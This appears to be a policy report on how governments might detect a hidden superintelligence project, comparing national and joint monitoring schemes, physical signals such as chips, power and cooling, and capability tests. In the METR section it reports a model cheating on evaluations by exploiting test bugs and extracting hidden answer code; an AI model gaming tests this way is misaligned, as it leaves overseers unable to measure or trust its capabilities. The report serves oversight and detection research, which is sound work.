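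In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) adds that resilience could give a country an advantage. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because nobody can foresee how failures will interact. Jackson expects AI to cause many such accidents. He compares developing advanced AI to a sprint, and using it afterwards to a marathon won by whoever accumulates the most benefit after subtracting the damage. He describes four futures, ranging from a large net benefit for the world to a large net cost. Resilience helps in all four, especially where AI does the most damage.

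In one of Jackson's illustrations, a country that loses the sprint has costs 5 per cent lower than the winner's and eventually overtakes it. How long that takes depends on the size of the costs. Suppose that AI gives the winner benefits of 100 a year and costs of 95, and that the runner-up starts five years later with the same benefits but costs of 90.25. The winner gains 5 a year and the runner-up 9.75, so the runner-up moves ahead a little over ten years after the winner started. If the winner's costs were only 20 a year, the annual gains would be 80 and 81, and the runner-up would not catch up until 405 years after the winner started. A small advantage in resilience therefore matters far more when AI does almost as much harm as good than when it is mostly beneficial.

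Jackson thinks countries that never joined the sprint could also benefit, since they would not have to pay for it. This is a serious argument for a middle power with a small budget. Few people understand how developers train frontier models, and an expert who spends a year estimating a foreign laboratory's progress could have spent that year working on the electricity grid.

Supporters of detection have two good answers. First, none of Jackson's four futures includes human extinction or global destruction, which are among the outcomes supporters most want to prevent and against which resilience is of limited use. Second, his runner-up needs time to catch up, and it would not have that time if the first ASI gave its owner lasting control or escaped control.

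The other answer is that the two kinds of work overlap. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection among the measures that would help however AI develops. Jackson notes that China's policy for spreading AI through its economy calls for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Officials who test domestic models for dangerous capabilities would help both a detection programme and the people defending hospitals. Intelligence officers who study foreign data centres would help much less with defending hospitals, so the objection is strongest against that part of a programme.

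A costed staffing plan would largely resolve this. The objection would be weak if the plan showed that most of the specialists could do both jobs, or that extra spending on resilience would achieve little.

### Surveillance, secrecy and pressure

According to AI Frontiers, the MAIM proposal lists "the professional activities of AI developers' scientists" among the things states might observe. A government could learn a lot from which researchers change jobs, whom they meet and what they stop publishing, but it would have to watch people who had done nothing wrong.

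Kapoor and Narayanan worry about this kind of expansion. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harms, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Restrictions on releasing models could lead to official approval for every new model, and then to limits on where researchers may travel. Such expansion has precedents. Terrorist attacks with dynamite encouraged the growth of the FBI's surveillance. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a back door in encryption for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

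Secrecy would make abuses harder to correct. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not justify restricting people's freedom with controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If the evidence for a warning were classified, the people affected could not judge whether to reject the warning.

The analysts would also come under political pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that estimates of AI risk rest on neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, and that forecasters' figures often differ by orders of magnitude. An analyst whose minister wanted a lower number would have little firm evidence to defend the original. Others would want a higher number. Common Dreams reports that on the day Wang wrote that superintelligence was arriving, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on ASI. An official warning would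 carry more weight than a social media post, so both sides would have more reason to influence it.

Good design could reduce these dangers. A programme could study companies, chips and models instead of individuals. It could get much of its domestic information from transparency rules, incident reports and protected whistleblowers, all of which Narayanan and Kapoor support. It could also record its analysts' disagreements and let an independent body review them. Politics would still influence ministers without a programme, because they would hear from companies and campaigners and have no analysts of their own to contradict them.

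The worry about surveillance would be much weaker if trials showed that nearly all of a warning's value came from information about organisations and machines. Political pressure would be harder to rule out. The best evidence against it would be several years of assessments that changed in response to new facts but not to changes of government.

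## The case for detecting it jointly instead

Governments could watch for ASI together. They would declare their own projects to one another, pool what they learned about other projects, and agree beforehand what should count as alarming. A joint system would avoid some of the problems of a national one, because an inspector with permission to enter a data centre does not need to spy on it. Several designs have been proposed, but no state has adopted any. They differ mainly in whether the United States and China, a coalition of middle powers, or every member would hold the power.

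### The United States and China in charge

The most detailed design is the agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, examine training runs and gather reports. Either council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the technical body's director-general could change a compute limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

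Besides capping new training runs, the draft would prohibit anyone from using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. Developers have already released many existing models openly, so governments could no longer stop people using them, but they could stop large modifications. Each member would have 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The member would move these clusters into declared facilities and give the technical body a register of them, updated at least every 90 days. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved it in writing.

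The draft defines ASI as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits is an attempt to build ASI. Because a breakthrough might need little compute, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods.

Members would declare their chips and large training runs, and inspectors would check the declarations. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would have to find anything undeclared. The technical body would pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The draft gives other members no general right to the raw data, though the council could invite some of them to its discussions and show them relevant secrets.

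A member that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days, and then request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the council agreed, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council acts by consensus, and the draft makes no exception for a council member whose own site is under suspicion, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory.

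The suspicious state could then act alone, because the draft allows any member with "credible evidence" of an ASI project to sabotage or attack it as a last resort. The council would review the attack afterwards, although the attacker might well have a seat on it. A state that objected could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and members could still attack it if it pursued ASI. The council could also amend the agreement without the consent of ordinary members, which gives them a further reason to hesitate before joining.

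States that never joined could host research that members had banned, or hire researchers whom the ban had put out of work. MIRI proposes that members deny these states advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, ban imports of their AI services, and offer supervised computing power to any that join. It accepts that better algorithms developed elsewhere might eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, but expects this to take many years for a state with little compute. Members could help search for projects in outside states but would not have to.

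Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest under certain conditions, though the room for one currently looks limited. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposes a gradual start. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home. Later they would open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other before major training runs. Notification alone would help with detection, because any large unannounced run would then be suspicious.

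### Middle powers first

Another proposal starts with middle powers, without either superpower. If they have no plan of their own, they may have to side with a superpower and hope that it can control what it builds and will respect their sovereignty afterwards.

Under the proposal, states would instead form a binding coalition, which would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. The population requirement amounts to about 1.6 billion people, more than three times the population of the European Union, so the coalition would need either India or a long list of other populous countries.

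Members would adopt a verification system like MIRI's and press other states to join it. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider kept pursuing dangerous research, they would impose sanctions, then embargoes, and finally total economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence. They would agree on the red lines and penalties in advance and impose the penalties together, so that no member faced retaliation alone.

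Inside the coalition, inspectors could collect evidence and members could share it under common rules. But nearly all frontier projects would be outside the coalition. Members' own intelligence agencies would presumably have to watch those, and each agency would decide how much raw intelligence to show the others. Even with fixed penalties, members would still have to agree that an American or Chinese laboratory had crossed a red line without being able to inspect it.

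If a member doubted the evidence, its partners would still expect it to cut trade with a superpower. The superpower could exploit this by threatening or rewarding members one at a time. Defenders of the proposal acknowledge the problem and suggest heavy penalties for members that defect, but they think the coalition would hold only if its leaders believed that ASI threatened their countries. A superpower might also accept enormous economic losses to get ASI first if it thought ASI was two to five years away.

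### An off-switch for every member

A third proposal would pool AI development the most, while also giving individual states the most power to stop it. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most frontier compute into a few remote sites and develop AI there. It would make decisions quickly, on the model of the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six western European countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority in the 1950s. Nobody could do AI research elsewhere above a compute threshold, which would fall as algorithms improved.

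The organisation would monitor all contact between its AI systems and the outside world, and national authorities would continuously oversee the organisation. Its members would share the technologies that its AI produced. This arrangement should give them far more of the underlying information than ordinary members would get under MIRI's agreement. Detection would also be easier, because the observers would already be inside the most advanced project and could follow its progress from month to month.

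A large enough minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch off a project's compute remotely if they decided it had become dangerous. A member could therefore lose its compute even if it and most other members thought the alarm was false. If a member refused inspections or ignored the organisation's decisions, the organisation could cut it off from the best models and eventually from all compute. In an extreme case, a state with the means could also attack a site, which is one reason for building the sites far from cities.

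The design's greatest danger is that the organisation itself would be closer to ASI than anyone else and might hide the fact or abuse its position. The off-switch is meant to guard against this. The superpowers would also have to make the largest concession, placing most of their frontier compute under common control. The design's supporters hope that France, Britain and the European Union could start a coalition and press the others to join.

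### What governments would gain by pooling

The simplest argument for joint detection is cost. MIRI notes that monitoring is expensive for a small economy and that small countries have less intelligence infrastructure. It expects the United States and China to join early and pay for much of the groundwork. Pooling records can also reveal discrepancies that separate records would not. If a manufacturer reports selling 10,000 chips to a country whose register lists only 7,000, inspectors know to ask about the other 3,000.

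A finding that several governments accept could also prevent a dangerous disagreement. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of its capabilities are often inaccurate. Two states could disagree about who was ahead, and might go to war because each expected to win. A joint assessment would help only if both governments trusted it, so each would need its own experts involved from the start.

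Joint detection might also reduce the number of secret projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks whether early monitoring agreements could help, and suggests that a secret data centre would be much less likely if the major powers began tracking the location of every AI chip. It also raises the possibility of banning data centres in bunkers or on submarines. Under rules like these, a government that hid a data centre would be breaking an agreement, and its rivals would have less reason to suspect that any large building is a secret data centre. MIRI's *The Coalition* adds that states may need the confidence a coalition provides before they commit resources to fighting a threat.

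### Vetoes, leaks and interested judges

MIRI's timetable allows five days for an explanation and 24 hours for access, so inspectors would be on site within about a week if the council agreed at once. That is quick enough if an intelligence explosion takes months. The council might not agree, which is a bigger risk than delay. Russia's veto in the UN Security Council protected Syria from punishment for violating its commitments on chemical weapons, and a superpower would have even more reason to protect its own ASI project.

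The voting rule therefore matters a great deal. Suppose that governments judge independently, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of judging a harmless project dangerous and a 60 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous one.

| Who must raise the alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of recognising a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both members of a two-state council | 0.25% | 36% |
| At least three of ten members | 1.2% | 99% |
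| At least one of ten members | 40% | Over 99.9% |

Requiring three of ten members to agree gives far better results than relying on any one government, because it reduces both false alarms and missed detections. But this advantage depends on the governments judging independently. If all ten relied on the same American satellite images, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and pooling their judgments would help little. They might also vote according to their interests. An ally of the accused country might see no danger whatever the evidence, and a country that had fallen behind might welcome an excuse to shut down the leader.

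In MIRI's design, the United States and China would judge violations, and they are also the states most likely to be accused of them. They have this role for a good reason, since neither would accept an agreement that others could use against it. But the system would therefore work better against third countries than against the two states that matter most.

Leaks are a serious problem too. Inspectors would see training code and data that could help a rival catch up, although they could not take copies away. Scher and colleagues accept this risk. They also require the technical body to share all its information with both superpowers, which conflicts with its duty to protect its sources. If American intelligence told the technical body about a hidden Chinese data centre, Beijing would receive the report too. Even if a Chinese engineer exposed the same site anonymously, the details could help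 Beijing identify them. Intelligence agencies would probably hold back their best evidence until they were ready to use it.

### Why national intelligence would still be needed

Joint designs still need national detection. Scher and colleagues give their technical body no full intelligence service of its own. They say one capable enough to reassure the members would be unprecedented, and unnecessary because states already have strong reasons to watch for ASI. Their agreement would also require the United States and China to each run an independent verification effort, using their existing intelligence agencies. A state that joined the council would therefore have to maintain much of what supporters of a national programme want.

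Nuclear inspection already works partly this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency has its own inspectors, but it used satellite images and documents from member states to investigate Iran's undeclared enrichment. Intelligence from members led it to demand a special inspection of North Korea's undeclared plutonium production. The agency had an authority to ask questions that no single government had, but it relied on governments for information about where to look.

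Both kinds of detection can still fail. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while secretly running a weapons programme that employed about 40,000 people, and Western intelligence did not understand the programme's size until defectors described it. MIRI's provisions for whistleblowers, which include asylum for them and their families, are partly meant to encourage such people to come forward sooner.

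The other designs also need national expertise. A middle-power coalition would depend on its members' intelligence agencies, and in the multi-sovereign design each member would need people who understood the monitoring data well enough to know when to use the off-switch. A country like Canada could save money by sharing a chip register, but without its own analysts it would vote on evidence that other governments had selected and interpreted.

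## Whether a hidden project shows in chips, power and buildings

A secret ASI project would need a site with specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and cooling. Researchers with no access to classified intelligence already measure many of the world's AI data centres using satellite images, permits and sales figures. They usually knew about the site already because its owner had announced it or a newspaper had mentioned it. Finding a site that nobody has mentioned is harder, and even an exact measurement of a building doesn't show what the chips inside are doing.

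### Chip production and sales

Analysts count AI chips in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a processor that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and a chip that performs twice as many operations a second counts as two. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that fewer than 20 factories can make chips of this kind, and recommends following chips from the factory to the customer rather than searching for secret data centres. A government with access to manufacturers' records could follow chips this way in some detail.

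Anyone else has to estimate. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the research organisation Epoch AI concluded from financial reports and analysts' figures in January 2026 that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Such totals help in comparing countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that if Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half as much as Nvidia. A very large Chinese project would therefore probably need foreign chips, and a surge of imports would be worth investigating.

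The surge could also come from legal chip imports for commercial use. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if China imported three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026, its own chipmakers could not match that amount of computing power before 2028, and perhaps not before 2029. Chinese cloud companies would presumably want most of the chips for ordinary customers.

Totals are much less useful for finding a single project. A hundred thousand H100s are less than 1 per cent of the January figure, and 10,000 are less than a tenth of 1 per cent. An estimate based on financial reports could easily be wrong by more than that.

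### Smuggling

Smuggled chips look like a stronger sign, because someone has made an effort to hide them. Investigators would look for shipments that never reach the declared buyer, or resellers whose customers own no data centre. Scher and Thiergart wanted governments to start tracking the resale of H100s closely in 2025.

But most smugglers probably have commercial motives. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so a Chinese company that wants to run a chatbot has the same reason to buy on the black market as a secret laboratory does. A smuggled shipment is therefore weak evidence of what the buyer plans to do with the chips.

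An absence of chip smuggling would also be weak evidence against a hidden project, because the project could rent computing abroad and import nothing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can rent many of these systems remotely, so a machine's location does not establish who uses it.

### Specialised suppliers

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Few companies make it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Even if Huawei then smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply, its chip output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

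An intelligence agency that watched a few memory makers could therefore estimate the maximum number of AI chips China could build. That maximum would be high, because 11 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028 would probably be more than a million H100-equivalents. The agency would also not learn which customers received the finished chips.

A large project would have to order transformers, gas turbines and industrial chillers well before it needed them, so the manufacturers might be among the first outsiders to know about it. But they also sell the same equipment to factories, hospitals and other data centres.

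### Electricity supply

A big data centre needs a grid connection or its own power station. Outsiders can look for substations, turbines and rows of backup generators in satellite images, and read permits. American data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses these documents to work out how much power an owner is planning for. In many other countries, no such documents are available online.

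The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tries the method on Colossus, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, runs about 200,000 chips. The local utility had marked two substations on a public satellite image, an existing 8 MW one and a future 150 MW one. An image from October 2025 shows a third, about as large as the 150 MW one, so the author inferred that it would supply a similar amount of power. This matches the utility's plans, but the utility had already announced them in May, so the test was not blind.

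Aerial photographs taken in spring 2025 also showed that xAI had 35 temporary gas turbines at a site where its permit allowed 15. The company began removing turbines after public complaints, and only 12 were visible by October. This suggests that aerial photographs can help check what a company says about its power supply. A hidden project would probably be harder to check, because the xAI site is on the edge of a city and is one of the most famous data centres in the world.

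Large power supplies no longer stand out as they once did. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 campuses above 100 MW that developers have announced since early 2021. The developers of the largest intend to generate their own electricity off the grid, so a private power station, which might once have looked suspicious, is now a normal part of a commercial plan.

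### Cooling and heat

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Modern AI data centres produce so much heat that their cooling equipment usually extends onto the roof or the surrounding ground, where analysts can count it. Epoch AI multiplies the number of cooling units by the capacity it expects from units of that type and size, then allows for heat from other equipment. This gives an estimate of the site's IT power, the electricity available to the computing hardware alone.

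The method can work very well. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But estimates for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. Epoch AI believes that about 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

It has also made at least one large error. Its analysts mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans on the outside but can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

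Infrared sensors can detect the heat. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that a resolution of 3.5 metres is enough to show when a site starts work, often days or weeks before the owner announces it. This would be valuable because a finished building can look much the same in ordinary images whether or not it is operating. But SatVu sells thermal satellite images, and the Federation of American Scientists still treats thermal imaging of data centres as a subject for future research. SatVu illustrates its service with a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Bitcoin mines also use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat, but they need have nothing to do with AI.

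### Construction

The best public evidence concerns construction, which takes many months, covers a large area and is visible in free images. The Federation of American Scientists used images from Google's archive and the European Space Agency's Sentinel satellites to follow a data centre that the Emirati company Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The data centre was planned to have 20 halls of 5 MW each.

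Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A Sentinel image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a strip of disturbed earth, even at a resolution of ten metres, so the claim was true. On 21 April 2025 the company said that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows that the builders had not finished laying the foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only around August, so this claim appears to have been false unless Khazna meant something unusual by "steel structures". The company had first promised to start operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it was promising to complete an initial phase in December 2026.

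So a single analyst with free images could show that a company was exaggerating its progress. But nobody could have told from the earliest image in the series, taken in May 2024, that a data centre was coming. It shows two fenced construction yards, some vehicles and a few temporary storage units.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* does similar work in China, following a campus in Inner Mongolia from land clearing in October 2023 to the opening of its third AI building in August 2026. The analysts judged whether a building was running by looking for coloured blurs where fans were turning, water vapour above the cooling towers, and cars parked outside. One of the campus's three zones lacks the cooling that AI work would need, so the analysts could tell AI halls from ordinary ones. They estimated the campus at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents. But Horinger was not a secret project. Work began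 with an official ceremony, and the estimates draw on company disclosures as well as images.

The largest sites are the easiest to follow. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, also in Memphis, as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 MW. By November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, at about 1,037 MW. The gap is smaller than the usual error, so the order could be wrong, but both sites are clearly large. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

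Satellite images are much less suited to finding unknown sites. The Federation of American Scientists warns that data centre buildings may be too generic to recognise, although a hall surrounded only by lorries and loading bays is probably a warehouse. Epoch AI has had some success when its analysts already knew roughly where to look. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data centre in an Ohio business park, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

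In December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the rest is presumably smaller, older or less discussed rather than secret, so a hidden project would be among many ordinary ones missing from the database. Public sources can also become restricted when governments most want them. Data Center Map's *Stargate UAE* carries a notice that only paying subscribers can now see addresses and coordinates in some countries, because of the situation in parts of the Middle East.

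### How much power, for how long

A rough calculation shows how large a hidden project would have to be. It depends on these assumptions:

- The project has 100,000 H100s.
- Each chip, with its share of the server around it, draws 1.3 kW.
- Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and the project gets 40 per cent of that on average.
- The training run takes 5 × 10^26 operations, the largest published estimate for any run as of September 2025.

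The power and time are then

power = 100,000 × 1.3 kW = 130 MW

time = (5 × 10^26) ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days

With a tenth of the chips, the project would draw 13 MW and take about four years. Cooling and other overheads would add roughly 20 to 50 per cent to the power in each case. Training with 8-bit numbers, a less precise format that most frontier developers probably now use, would halve the time. Epoch AI rates the H100 at 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second in that format, and at that rate the larger project would finish in about 73 days and the smaller one in two years.

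A new 130 MW site is a big industrial development, whereas a 13 MW site is one among hundreds. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports 633 "hyperscale and large" data centres in China alone in 2023, a higher figure presumably because the Chinese category includes smaller sites. Most of these data centres probably have nothing to do with AI, since AI accounted for less than a fifth of the electricity that data centres used in 2024.

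Newer chips do the same work with less power. Epoch AI credits Colossus 2 with 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects about two million on 1,000 MW at a site in Abu Dhabi in early 2028. Dividing IT power by computing capacity gives the following:

| Hardware | Power per H100-equivalent | Power for 100,000 | Power for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, 2026 | 2.1 kW | 210 MW | 21 MW |
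| H100s, as assumed above | 1.3 kW | 130 MW | 13 MW |
| Colossus 2, 2026 | 0.85 kW | 85 MW | 8.5 MW |
| Stargate UAE, projected for 2028 | 0.5 kW | 50 MW | 5 MW |

The 145-day project would need about 50 MW with the chips planned for Abu Dhabi, and about four times as much with the chips at Horinger. Epoch AI says that sites below 100 MW are harder to find, so a secret Chinese project that used only domestic chips should be much easier to find than one of the same capacity that used the latest American chips.

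The scale that should worry a government is also changing. On the same assumptions, Colossus 2 could complete the whole run in 13 days. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a project that stays small to avoid notice will fall further behind its open competitors. This is somewhat reassuring while the competitors are still racing, but if they had all stopped under an agreement, a small secret project would not fall behind.

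### What weakens the signals

Better algorithms roughly triple the efficiency of training each year, according to an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. At that rate, the 13 MW project in the calculation above could wait two years and then finish in a little over five months, because it would need only a ninth of the computation. It would finish about a year and a half before an identical project that started immediately and kept its original methods. Algorithms may improve even faster if AI takes over more of AI research.

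Developers can also spread a training run over several places. Google trained its Gemini models across multiple data centres, and Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined state could eventually pool many modest sites at an acceptable cost. A site with 5,000 H100s would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to reveal the site. Their forecast rests mainly on small-scale research and on what Google has disclosed about its own network, and they admit that nobody knows how far the technique will go.

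The project might also build nothing and use existing data centres. A commercial data centre can switch to different work without any change on the outside, and Epoch AI notes that the deals through which AI companies rent computing are often secret. Its data list Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its competitor SpaceXAI, which no satellite image could have revealed.

These effects multiply, so an efficient algorithm on efficient chips needs fewer and smaller sites. A state with good satellites would probably notice the construction of a new building for a project of several hundred megawatts, even if it misjudged the purpose. It would probably not notice a project of around ten megawatts in an existing building unless it had a reason to look.

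### Missing chips and people who know

Supporters of detection can reply that a building is easier to hide than everything that goes into it. Scher and Thiergart accept that a state could probably conceal a cluster of 5,000 chips, which is one of their reasons for tracking the chips themselves. A government that had followed the chips from the factory could notice that several thousand were missing without having to find the building.

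This is a good reply, but its strength depends on which state is watching which. China cannot question Nvidia as the United States can, and outsiders will find it much harder to count the chips that Chinese factories make. Tracking that starts now would also miss the millions of chips already sold, although these will matter less as they age. And it would do little to expose a company that uses its own chips for something it has not disclosed, because an American laboratory with a million legally bought chips would have none missing.

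People are harder to replace than chips, and they can reveal a hidden project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for hidden data centres as a separate problem from checking known ones. It describes six main ways to verify an agreement, three of which rely on staff: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The other three use devices in or attached to the chips, and these are of little use until someone has found the chips. The paper lists satellite images and open sources only as less robust supplements. National intelligence is the only one of the six that a state may be able to use entirely on its own.

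Whether a project stayed hidden would depend on how many people knew about it and how loyal they were. Spreading it over twenty sites would make each one less conspicuous, but would also require twenty sets of technicians, any of whom might wonder why an office park needs so much cooling. Taking over one commercial data centre would involve far fewer people. In that case, the best lead might be that several well-known researchers had stopped publishing at about the same time.

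Scher and colleagues would combine all these sources, from power monitoring and supply-chain records to whistleblowers, because each is weak alone. An extra 13 MW at a commercial data centre is little evidence of a hidden project, but it would be stronger evidence if 10,000 chips had recently disappeared from a distributor's records and a group of experienced AI engineers had just moved to the same town.

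## Whether the capability itself can be observed

Even a perfect count of the chips in a building would not show what the models trained there can do. To judge that, a government has to test the models, find out how much of the developer's research they carry out, or infer their abilities from what the developer publishes and how it behaves. Testing is the easiest because anyone can buy access to a released model, but it covers only models that the developer finished some time ago and was willing to sell.

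### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR gives a model tasks that people have also attempted, and uses the time people needed as a measure of difficulty. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, it set OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people anything from a few minutes to a day. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In its simplest form the curve is

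p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time a person needs for it, b is how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. A stricter standard gives a much shorter horizon. If b is 1, the model reaches 80 per cent success only on tasks a quarter as long as h.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces METR's time horizon from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. To estimate the horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the measurement had become noisier.

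Cheating made matters worse. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. By cheating METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

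| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left it with no data on several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval runs from 13 hours to more than five years of full-time work. METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

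A government looking for dangerous capabilities might also want to score tests differently, because a model that fails a test by breaking into its hidden files has still shown some hacking skill.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the November results, which cover only public models. According to The Information's account of these results, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the task length they can handle doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach about ten working weeks by late 2027.

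The models did much worse where the work called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of developers' recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to questions such as which research direction to pursue.

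A long horizon is therefore evidence of ASI only to the extent that skill at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that so far it mostly doesn't. He uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that it completes much shorter tasks in real work than in benchmarks. OpenAI's internal horizon, measured at 80 per cent success, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's chart implied. He had little or no comparable data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration.

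Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes further and argues that the chart reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. METR's original tasks had automatic scoring and involved no other people or AI agents. Few of them punished mistakes or required a model to use a limited resource sparingly. The human times came from a small and unrepresentative group. These are good reasons not to assume that a model with a 40-hour horizon can do any week of someone's job. But because every model faces the same tasks, they are weaker reasons to ignore a change from one model to the next, which would matter more to a detection programme.

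### One model, two scores

The same model can also get very different results on the same test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the nonprofit that runs the test gave the model two scores, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

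The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that its Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and that each model has to decide what to write down and carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness lets Astra use features that OpenAI built for it. These preserve its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did:

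| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

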